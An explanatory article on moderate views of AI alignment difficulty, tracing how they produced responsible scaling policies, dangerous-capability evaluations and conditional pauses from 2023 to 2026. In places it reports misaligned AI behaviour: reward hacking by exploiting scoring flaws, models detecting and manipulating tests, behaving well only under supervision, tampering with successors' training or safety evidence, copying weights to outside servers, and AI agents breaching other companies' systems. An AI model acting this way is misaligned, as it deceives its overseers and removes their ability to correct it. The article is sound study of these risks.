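# Moderate views of AI alignment difficulty and the case for conditional scaling limits and evaluations

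## Frontier AI, alignment and the rules proposed for it

A conditional scaling limit is a rule that lets a company keep building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) unless specified evidence of danger appears and the company lacks adequate safeguards. Proposals for such rules took shape in 2023. Much of their support came from people who feared a catastrophe from advanced AI but thought that alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, was difficult but not hopeless. The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step supervision.

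Under the proposed program, developers keep building but test each new model for particular dangerous abilities. If a test finds one, they must stop until stronger safeguards are in place. A company that voluntarily adopts such a rule usually calls it a responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. A week later, METR, a testing organisation then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a general outline of the idea. METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough on their own and hoped they would serve as practice for regulation built on the same kind of tests. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all drew on the companies' documents.

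### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. It gains its abilities through training, not from programmers writing them in. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the error in each output, and uses an algorithm to adjust the connections to reduce that error. For text, the network is mostly trained to predict the next word.

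The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound to become a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not yet reliably behave as intended. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, and much of the practical work of alignment happens at this stage. People or automatic checkers score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, the company combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, filters, a web browser or a tool for running code, and releases the result as a product.

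The connection strengths are called the model's weights. They are numbers in a file, and for practical purposes that file is the model. Anyone who copies it and has enough computers can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. This is why so much of the text of rules about dangerous models covers computer security.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers also get more from each operation over time, and a 2024 estimate cited in the report puts that efficiency gain at two to six times a year. The two gains multiply, so in an example from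 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), three times the compute and three times the efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

To engineers, scaling means making models larger and training them with more data and compute, which has tended to make them better at most things. Writers on scaling policies use the word more broadly. METR also counted better tools, better prompting and additional fine-tuning as scaling, since each can make a model more capable without a new training run. In this broader sense, a scaling limit is a limit on what a model can do, and a cap on chips or compute would be only one way to impose it.

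### Why a new model needs testing

More compute generally improves a model, but it is hard to know in advance which skills it will add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict when a specific ability will appear, and that they understand the inner workings of models too poorly to tell by inspecting the weights.

Anthropic's first scaling policy called for a safety margin, so that a reassuring test result would still hold after the model had been scaled up sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. Its methods could not produce predictions as confident as the policy required, and it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because model abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale.

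A model's ability can also change after training ends. Many recent systems work through a problem in written steps before answering, and they do better on hard mathematics and science when they have more computing time to do so. Software that gives a model memory, tools and the means to plan can turn a system that answers questions into an agent that completes projects. A developer who tests only the bare model may therefore underestimate the abilities of the system that customers, or thieves, will eventually have. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Anthropic's 2024 review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

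An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It is like a driving test, in which the examiner checks whether the learner can park and whether they keep to the speed limit, then has to infer from half an hour on a few streets how they will drive for years. Evaluations that developers, government bodies or other outsiders run before a model's public release are usually called pre-deployment testing. An example is the US government's voluntary tests of hacking ability, which a White House official described as final in August 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how results would be published.

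Test results are weak evidence of what an AI model can do in real use. Test questions sometimes turn up in a model's training data, and scores then overstate its ability. Safety researchers worry more about tests that understate ability. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. It is hard to prove with much confidence that no prompt would have worked.

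Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. Anthropic's plan from October 2024, for example, includes checks on who gets access, automatic filters that screen requests and answers in real time, monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns afterwards, and a team that responds when someone gets round the other safeguards. Security for the model's weights is a further measure. Any one safeguard can fail, so developers use several, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

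### Misuse and misalignment

Two dangers run through the whole debate, and they call for different tests and different protections.

Misuse means that a person gets a capable model to help with something harmful. METR's leading example in 2023 was biological weapons. METR thought someone with enough expertise could probably already build one, so it worried about a model that gives that expertise to people who lack it, for instance by walking them through laboratory procedures. It therefore required that users, including the company's own staff, be unable to get such help from the model, and that nobody be able to steal the weights and remove the restrictions. A developer that could not prevent users from getting this help should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until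 its security improves. Anthropic's version 3.4 still has a threshold of this kind, for systems that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

Misalignment is a failure in the system itself, in which the model pursues something its developers and users did not intend. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards whatever scores well, and the score only approximates what the developer wanted. A model that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring is reinforced along with one that does the job properly. In a chatbot the result may be no worse than flattery or a faked answer. Anthropic's policy focuses on systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal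 what they do. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

Researchers call the most extreme form of misalignment loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that systems did not yet have the abilities for this. Rozen noted that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' computer systems. Those breaches were far short of loss of control, but they moved the discussion from laboratory demonstrations to incidents with real victims.

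The practical difference is whether the adversary is a person outside the model or the model itself. To guard against misuse, a developer tests whether the model has a dangerous skill, then protects it from bad users and thieves. To guard against misalignment, the developer also needs to know what the model is inclined to do, and the model may interfere with the test. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing". The protections are more like those a bank uses against a dishonest employee: limited access, review of the code the model writes, and monitoring of its work.

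Some abilities matter for both misuse and misalignment. METR's other example in 2023 was "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. A hostile government could release such a system on purpose, or the system could conceivably copy its own weights to outside servers. METR's main remedy for both risks was very good information security.

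Both dangers are catastrophic. The program was not designed to address lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots or everyday fraud, which have their own research and proposed remedies.

### The main organisations

Anthropic makes Claude and has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) more publicly than any rival has revised its equivalent. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. METR, a non-profit, evaluates what AI agents can do on their own and helped design the first scaling policies.

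Governments have set up bodies, often called safety institutes, to test advanced models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The last change follows President Trump's campaign to have Americans say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. Most of the events relevant here took place while the American body was called CAISI.

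The American body has worked by agreement with companies under each of its names. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is now to arrange voluntary testing and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Misalignment is not among the examples.

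### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic's first RSP takes effect on the 19th, and METR publishes its general outline on the 26th.
- August 2024: The US institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the US institute as CAISI, by NIST's account.
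- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its RSP, which removes its commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI adds Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, as reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
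- 11 October 2026: The Telegraph reports that Washington has dropped its request that developers keep unreleased models from Britain's institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISSI staff are answering informally to a White House office, in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

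## The view that alignment is hard but tractable

The moderate view is that aligning advanced AI is hard and could fail catastrophically, but that effort and warning substantially improve the odds. Moderates think that the chance of catastrophe if developers make no special effort to prevent one (the default risk) is serious, but that nobody knows it precisely. They also think the problem is highly tractable, meaning that extra effort would greatly lower the risk.

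A published "probability of doom" usually hides these differences because it already accounts for the effort its author expects people to make. Someone who says 15% may believe the risk would be 50% if people did nothing, and that work on the problem will remove most of it. Another person may give the same figure but believe no amount of work would change it. Only the first person has much reason to fund safety research.

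### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six months before the company adopted a scaling policy, divides scenarios for the difficulty of alignment into three groups. In the optimistic scenarios, safety failures in advanced AI pose very little risk of catastrophe, and alignment can largely be achieved with existing techniques, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers against written principles. The main remaining dangers would be deliberate misuse and the upheaval from automation and shifts in international power.

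In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is "a possible or even plausible outcome". Preventing it takes a great deal of research and engineering, but people can do it if they work hard enough. In the pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", because people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than themselves or dictate its values. In that case, nobody should build very advanced AI.

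The moderate view resembles Anthropic's intermediate scenarios, but Anthropic did not say that the world was in one. It gave no probabilities and called a wide range of scenarios plausible. It concentrated on the intermediate ones because safety research would make the most difference there, so its focus is not evidence about how hard the problem is. Anthropic wrote that in "medium-easy" cases, developers could make a lot of progress by refining techniques such as Constitutional AI. In "medium-hard" cases, the best bet might be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the calculations inside a network are doing. A "near-pessimistic" case could call for halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

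Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It therefore proposed to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be sufficient, but under this rule years of good behaviour from weaker models would not be enough.

### Estimates of the risk and of what effort could do

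Paul Christiano has put numbers on more of these judgements than most people in the field. He led language model alignment at OpenAI, then ran the Alignment Research Center, and by 2023 was leading the push for responsible scaling policies, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he distinguished the size of the likely loss from its "elasticity", meaning how much effort would reduce it. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation, and that a good theoretical understanding of the problem, shared by enough people, might cut that to 5%. One additional researcher might account for a thousandth of the improvement, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which he thought was a good return on a career.

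His figure was lower than those of many colleagues because he saw several "saving throws", a term from tabletop games for a dice roll that can avert a disaster. He saw about a two-in-three chance that a non-trivial alignment problem exists, and gave researchers at least a one-in-three chance of solving it on paper in advance. Developers might also cope by trial and error, or people might decline to build a system they knew was dangerous. If each of the last two safeguards had an even chance of working, the remaining risk would be 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 11%.

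The even chances are only illustrative, and multiplying them is valid only if the saving throws are independent, which Christiano pointed out they are not. A society too incompetent to succeed at the research is also more likely to fail at restraint. On the other hand, a little progress on each front can be enough to prevent disaster when progress on any one of them would not be.

Christiano's later figures vary a good deal, mostly because he was answering different questions. He gave the 2021 figure in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

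| Date | What Christiano estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Expected loss of the future's value through failure to align AI | 10% |
| December 2021 | The same loss | 10% to 20% |
| 2023 | Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| 2023 | Takeover by those systems or by smarter AI that they go on to build | 22% |
| 2023 | Death of most humans, from any cause, within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
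| 2023 | Irreversible damage to humanity's future, from any cause, within the same ten years | 46% |

The 46% includes many ways of spoiling the future without AI seizing control, so it is a poor guide to how hard alignment is. Christiano also asked readers to treat the 2023 numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days.

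Christiano gave his most direct estimate of tractability in the discussion that followed. He thought the chance of takeover by human-built AI would be about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected, so those efforts would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. The comparison is rough because he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since a company that wants a working product will do some of the safety work anyway. But it shows how someone can give a fairly low final estimate of the risk and still think the work matters enormously.

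Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of scaling policies, gave a higher figure of 50% on "a somewhat related question", according to a list of estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The same list gives 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, about 30% for the average person working on alignment, and above 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist.

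In 2023 Karnofsky called his approach a "playbook", meaning a set of measures that each help somewhat, even if people neglect the others. He contrasted this with a plan, which people need when failure is almost certain unless several specific things all go right. He thought humanity had a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought four kinds of work could improve that chance: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful AI company that was more careful than its rivals.

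For each kind of work, Karnofsky asked what both a small improvement and a great success would do. Modestly better ways of checking an AI's work might make training accurate enough for the first roughly human-level systems to turn out aligned. Security that made stealing a model's weights take months could be worthwhile even if a determined government would eventually succeed. A careful company with a lead of several months could spend it on safety research done largely by AI. Karnofsky considered this last idea the trickiest and the most likely to backfire, since an AI company can also do enormous harm. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, who held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

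### The logistic success curve

Whether small improvements are worth making depends on how likely success is to begin with. Yudkowsky discussed this in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue about computer security published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One character hopes that good advice could raise a badly run project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The other replies that the odds against success may be 1,000,000 to 1. Advice that made success five times as likely would bring them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance would still round to 0%. If a project starts with a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

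The curve is a standard formula. If *p* is the probability of success and *x* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), then

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

A small increase in *x* raises the chance of success, *p*, by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. The gain is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when *p* is near 0% or 100%. Doubling the odds of success raises a 50% chance to 67%, a 10% chance to 18%, and a 1% chance to about 2%.

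Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked log odds as a measure of progress. He imagined a breakthrough that both men considered very important, which might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The odds of survival roughly double in each case, so the two could agree about how much the research had achieved and still disagree about whether it had made anyone noticeably safer.

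The comparison assumes that a given amount of work multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. This holds in a simple model where success requires research to reach some threshold of quality, the quality achieved follows a logistic distribution, and work raises its average. In real research, work may improve the odds less evenly. For example, a method that detects nine out of ten kinds of deception could be worth very little if a capable system finds the tenth.

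In February 2026, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said that he did not model the situation with a logistic success curve, on which people must either adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for or face near-certain disaster. He aimed to reduce risk "on the margin". A logistic curve implies that choice only for someone who starts with a very low chance of success, so Karnofsky was rejecting the pessimists' starting point. At his earlier figure of 50%, the same curve would make modest improvements unusually valuable.

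### The case that ordinary engineering will suffice

People who expect alignment to be easy argue that developers want it. A company cannot sell an assistant that ignores its customers' instructions, so it has a commercial reason to find and fix such failures. AI Impacts noted that many machine-learning researchers expect to solve problems as they come up. If AI abilities grow gradually, engineers should first see most failures in systems too weak to do lasting damage.

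Christiano gave this position some support. Pessimists often argue that safe AI is a small target in a vast space of possible programs. He replied that programs that do your taxes are a small target too, and developers manage to find them. He also observed that well-defined problems in computer science usually prove either impossible or soluble within a few years or decades, rather than possible but extremely hard. By June 2022, he gave that comparison less weight. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) noted that researchers usually pick problems they have some hope of solving, but they took up alignment because it was important, so there is no guarantee that it is soluble.

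His main objection to relying on ordinary engineering is that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure may not force them to solve it before the stakes become very high. A model that behaves well only because it expects supervision may please customers as much as one that would behave well unsupervised. Moderates can accept that product development will fix many failures, but they doubt that it will fix the ones customers never see.

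### The case that present methods will almost certainly fail

The pessimists' best argument is that developers reward behaviour but have no direct way to install motives, so they may end up with a system whose strange, inhuman mix of drives happens to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training. When the system becomes more powerful, or meets situations unlike those in its training, the same drives could lead it to do something catastrophic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, though he thinks the conclusion does not follow.

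Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks that above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. He also agrees that a takeover could be abrupt, that there may be no alarm that everyone recognises in time, and that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time failure would be irreversible.

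Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about what people can learn before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Researchers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures and measure how well they understand a network's workings. Developers train models continuously as ability rises, so a method need not work across a single leap from low to high intelligence. In most fields, checking research is also much easier than producing it, so people may be able to use alignment research done by AI. Christiano expects AI to help substantially with that research before it becomes that dangerous.

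Much of the moderate view depends on that last expectation. *The Checklist*, an outline of what success in AI safety would involve, places the hardest challenges in a period when the best models are broadly superhuman. It says that if adequate safeguards exist by then, it will probably be because AI had already greatly accelerated safety research. But the same systems may accelerate capabilities research at least as much.

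The two sides also draw different lessons from biology. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans want many other things. Pessimists expect a similar mismatch between what developers reward and what an AI comes to want. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because developers can deliberately shape training. He finds it plausible that careful breeding for friendliness and obedience would produce both, although it might fail at levels of ability far beyond today's humans.

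None of this establishes that alignment is tractable. Christiano concluded that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". Society had put very little effort into it, so past failures by a small group of researchers proved little. He was gloomier about institutions. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. He thought people might well fail to solve alignment even if it turned out to be easy.

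Pessimists deny that alignment research can make it safe to keep building powerful AI in the time available, but they can still think other efforts are useful. Many think that stopping development would work.

### Borderline cases

Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks effort is useless does not hold the moderate view, even though the figure matches Christiano's from 2019. If no research or safeguard can lower the risk, the only choice is whether advanced AI is worth a 10% risk. A person who puts the risk at 50% and thinks effort is decisive is a clear example of a moderate, despite sounding far more alarmed.

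Someone who, like Anthropic in 2023, holds all three scenarios open is harder to classify. Suppose this person gives the optimistic scenarios a probability of 30%, the intermediate ones 40% and the pessimistic ones 30%. Suppose also that catastrophe never happens in the optimistic scenarios and always happens in the pessimistic ones, while effort in the intermediate ones cuts its chance from 80% to 20%. Effort then lowers the total risk from 62% to 38%, and this reduction of 24 percentage points makes the person a moderate. If the intermediate scenarios had a probability of only 2%, the same effort would lower the risk by about one point. A moderate must therefore give substantial weight to the scenarios in which work changes the outcome, rather than merely consider them possible.

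Warnings can matter even in the pessimistic scenarios. The calculation assumes that people build dangerous systems whatever they learn. Anthropic said its role in such a world would be to gather evidence that safety techniques could not work and to warn people. If the warning persuaded them to stop, the benefit would be larger than calculated.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The philosopher Will MacAskill restated the view in 2025. He described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high (for example, 1% to 40%) and recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of many measures that each help a little. This approach is similar to Karnofsky's 2023 playbook.

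By February 2026, Karnofsky had changed his mind, mainly about politics. He had hoped for a consensus in favour of regulation strong enough to keep risks low, and was disappointed by how little interest there was. He still thought companies could reduce the risk, but not that their policies alone could make it very low.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist and published in September, describes alignment as unsolved and gives no probability of catastrophe. Pachocki wrote that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations, and will probably not develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He pointed to that summer's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents respected a rule against tricking people but did other things that violated the spirit of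 their training.

Pachocki also reported that OpenAI's main method of detecting misbehaviour, reading a model's written reasoning, was becoming less effective. Yet he thought the difficulties "not necessarily insurmountable", and he judged the company's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2019, Christiano had said that his optimism would depend on how models behaved in new situations, whether simple oversight worked, and how much progress alignment research made. By Pachocki's account, alignment research was advancing but oversight was getting harder.

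Pachocki's position is still moderate, since he expects work to improve the outcome, but he makes this depend on having enough time. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped developers would slow down voluntarily until they share common safety standards. In 2023 Anthropic had said it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the speed it expected, whereas Pachocki treated speed as something developers and governments could and should change.

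Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that same month that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to produce one. His figure is similar to some of Christiano's, although it is for a worse outcome and has a fixed deadline.

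Pachocki and Hubinger both work for companies that profit from building AI, and it suits those companies to believe that alignment is tractable. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for their admissions that theories and plans are missing. These statements come from a few prominent people, so they cannot show how opinion across the field has shifted. Those people still believed that effort on alignment helps, but their doubts were now about whether developers would leave enough time for it.

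## Why this view led to conditional rules

A person who thinks alignment is hard but solvable wants time for safety work, but doesn't know how much time that work needs or how soon AI will become dangerous. Halting development immediately could forgo years of benefits while the danger is still distant, but building at full speed could leave no time for the safety work. A conditional rule postpones the choice until tests provide some evidence of danger.

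A small group turned this idea into a policy program between 2022 and 2024. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, two of the main contributors, both said that a well-enforced worldwide pause would be safer, but they backed conditional rules partly because they expected many more people to accept them.

### The founding texts, 2022 to 2024

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, wrote that a careful AI company may cause a catastrophe if it moves too fast, but if it moves too slowly, someone less careful may get there first and cause one. Karnofsky proposed starting with tests for dangerous AI. Leading companies would promise not to build or deploy systems that failed, newer companies would feel pressure to promise the same, and governments would eventually write the promises into regulations and treaties.

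Few such tests existed. Beth Barnes led a team at the Alignment Research Center that was trying to develop them, with advice from Christiano and Karnofsky. The team later became METR. *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023) presented evaluations as a promising way to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The team was also considering standards that would make further scaling depend on test results, though it wrote on an early METR web page that it was not yet sure it would set any.

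*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) connected the tests to decisions about training. Its authors, who included Christiano and staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wanted developers to test both what a model could do and what it was inclined to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it was capable enough to cause extreme harm when misused or misaligned. They counted as extreme, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

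They wrote that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or interrupt one already under way, but they did not say which results would be worrying enough. The developer could then look for the cause, change the training method or train a weaker model. They also advised companies not to promise investors or customers a release date, since test results might delay it.

In its September 2023 outline, METR asked each company to write down in advance which AI abilities it could not yet handle safely and what protections would change that. METR thought adequate protection might require major scientific advances if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed up the arrival of such a model. In that case, a company could commit to pausing indefinitely until those advances came.

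The same month, Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that when one company's model failed a test, other companies should also pause work on similar models. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Respondents had to decide for themselves which capabilities were dangerous enough.

By October, supporters of conditional rules were arguing with people who wanted an unconditional pause. Christiano wrote that a very good scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold, and that a lasting, effectively enforced global pause would cut it further if it covered the production of some computing hardware as well as training. He thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and didn't want it to be the only option. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West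 alone, because developers could catch up quickly afterwards if chip production continued, and some work might move to countries with laxer rules.

Christiano did not regard company promises as a replacement for law. He expected that some developers would not make them and that oversight would be inadequate, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. After readers worried that its outline implied otherwise, METR edited it that month to say that it did not intend scaling policies as a substitute for regulation. According to a note, readers had also feared that METR would seem to consider conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, even one that could be made global and reliable. According to the note, views on pausing varied within METR, which did not take a common position.

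Karnofsky went further and said that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current trajectory. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one, such as a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and stockpile chips. When the ban ended, progress could be faster than if there had been no ban. He thought he would welcome a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support, and would oppose a poorly enforced executive order that the next president was likely to cancel.

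Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, called scaling policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have in mind a condition for ending it, and could press companies and governments to adopt that condition. He thought careful testing could show what a model was able to do, but that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over would choose not to. He therefore wanted policies to state explicitly that the safety test for such models was still undefined. If researchers could not define one by learning to understand what happens inside the models, companies would be unable to scale further and would have to move resources into that research.

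A defender of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause replied that a company deciding for itself when to resume scaling faces the same competitive pressure that discouraged it from stopping. The defender wanted outside bodies to decide instead, and to allow more scaling only after the company had shown that it was safe.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper called for government requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows. Until the regulations were complete, companies should make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if particular dangerous abilities appeared. The paper also called for governments to be ready to license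 the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary.

Karnofsky stated the idea in general form in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. If a model has a given ability, specified protections must be in place, and the developer will delay development or deployment if they are not ready. A company could promise this voluntarily, or a regulator could require it. Karnofsky also outlined a possible timetable in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation based on methods that had worked might be possible in "two or so years", around late 2026.

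### From the belief to the rule

None of these texts gives the whole argument as a numbered list, but together they rely on five premises:

1. Nobody knows how difficult alignment will be, or when AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. Tests or minor incidents will reveal the danger early enough for people to act.
3. People can specify safeguards that would make a dangerous ability acceptable, and can tell whether those safeguards work.
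4. Developers will test honestly and stop when their rules tell them to.
5. Evidence of danger will persuade governments to impose similar rules on everyone.

If these claims are true, developers should continue scaling while tests show no unacceptable danger, stop when their safeguards are inadequate for the danger, and help governments make these rules law.

The uncertainty in the first premise explains why the rule is conditional. If people knew that alignment was easy, they would have little reason to accept delays, and if they knew it was impossible, they would have no reason to wait for a test before stopping. But uncertainty can justify continuing only if evidence of danger will appear early enough for people to stop before harm occurs.

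Christiano expected that stronger signs of dangerous abilities would usually appear before a catastrophe, and judged it more than 90% likely that the next threshold in Anthropic's first policy would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Hubinger added that dangerous abilities tend to develop together, so a company could test the ones that policymakers found easiest to understand. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious, warning that tests for dangerous abilities "cannot reliably rule them out" and calling for large safety margins.

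The premise about safeguards is easier to satisfy for some dangers than for others. A company can describe reasonably well what it would take to stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model, but it has much less idea how to show that a superhuman system is trustworthy. Hubinger's blank space is an honest response to this, though the default must then be to stop, and the argument depends more on the premise that developers will comply. Still, the people drafting the rules don't need to foresee every threat. Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment primer that protecting a model's weights from theft would help against many dangers, including some nobody had thought of.

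A halt by one company leaves its rivals free to continue, so supporters hoped that test results would persuade governments to act. They also expected company policies to make regulation easier. METR thought that companies following their own rules would work out the details of testing and train people whom regulators could later hire. Hubinger argued that governments can intervene relatively easily when most of an industry has accepted a safety standard and a few companies are ignoring it.

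A company needs a warning early, while there is time to build protections, but officials may act only on much clearer evidence, which may come later. Looking back after two and a half years, Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a mistake to imagine a single risk threshold that would come early enough for companies to avoid imposing significant danger and late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

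### Why people who disagree could accept it

According to METR, a conditional rule should appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it is too early to worry, because each group expects the rule to lead to the outcome it already favours. People who expect dangerous abilities soon would expect the rule to stop development soon. People who think the worries are overblown would expect the tests to find nothing, so the rule would require little beyond the testing.

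Karnofsky hoped for an even wider coalition. It could include people who thought the dangers were real but expected companies to solve them in time, perhaps by studying more advanced systems. It could also include people who thought the risk was fairly small and cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought it would be valuable for them all to agree that some conditions would justify a pause, even if they later argued about which ones.

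The rule is also easier to accept because the biggest sacrifices it requires lie in the future. Hubinger observed that companies and governments are generally more willing to give up potential gains than present ones. This helps explain why a company might agree to the rule, but it also means the promise gets harder to keep as the halt approaches.

METR acknowledged that the compromise depended on the evaluations being "sufficiently accurate". Someone who wants a pause because they don't trust any available test has no reason to accept a rule that relies on one, and someone who thinks current systems are already too risky will not want to wait for the next test result. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky accepted that the framework would probably never be conservative enough for some people who thought the dangers were huge and imminent.

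### A worked example

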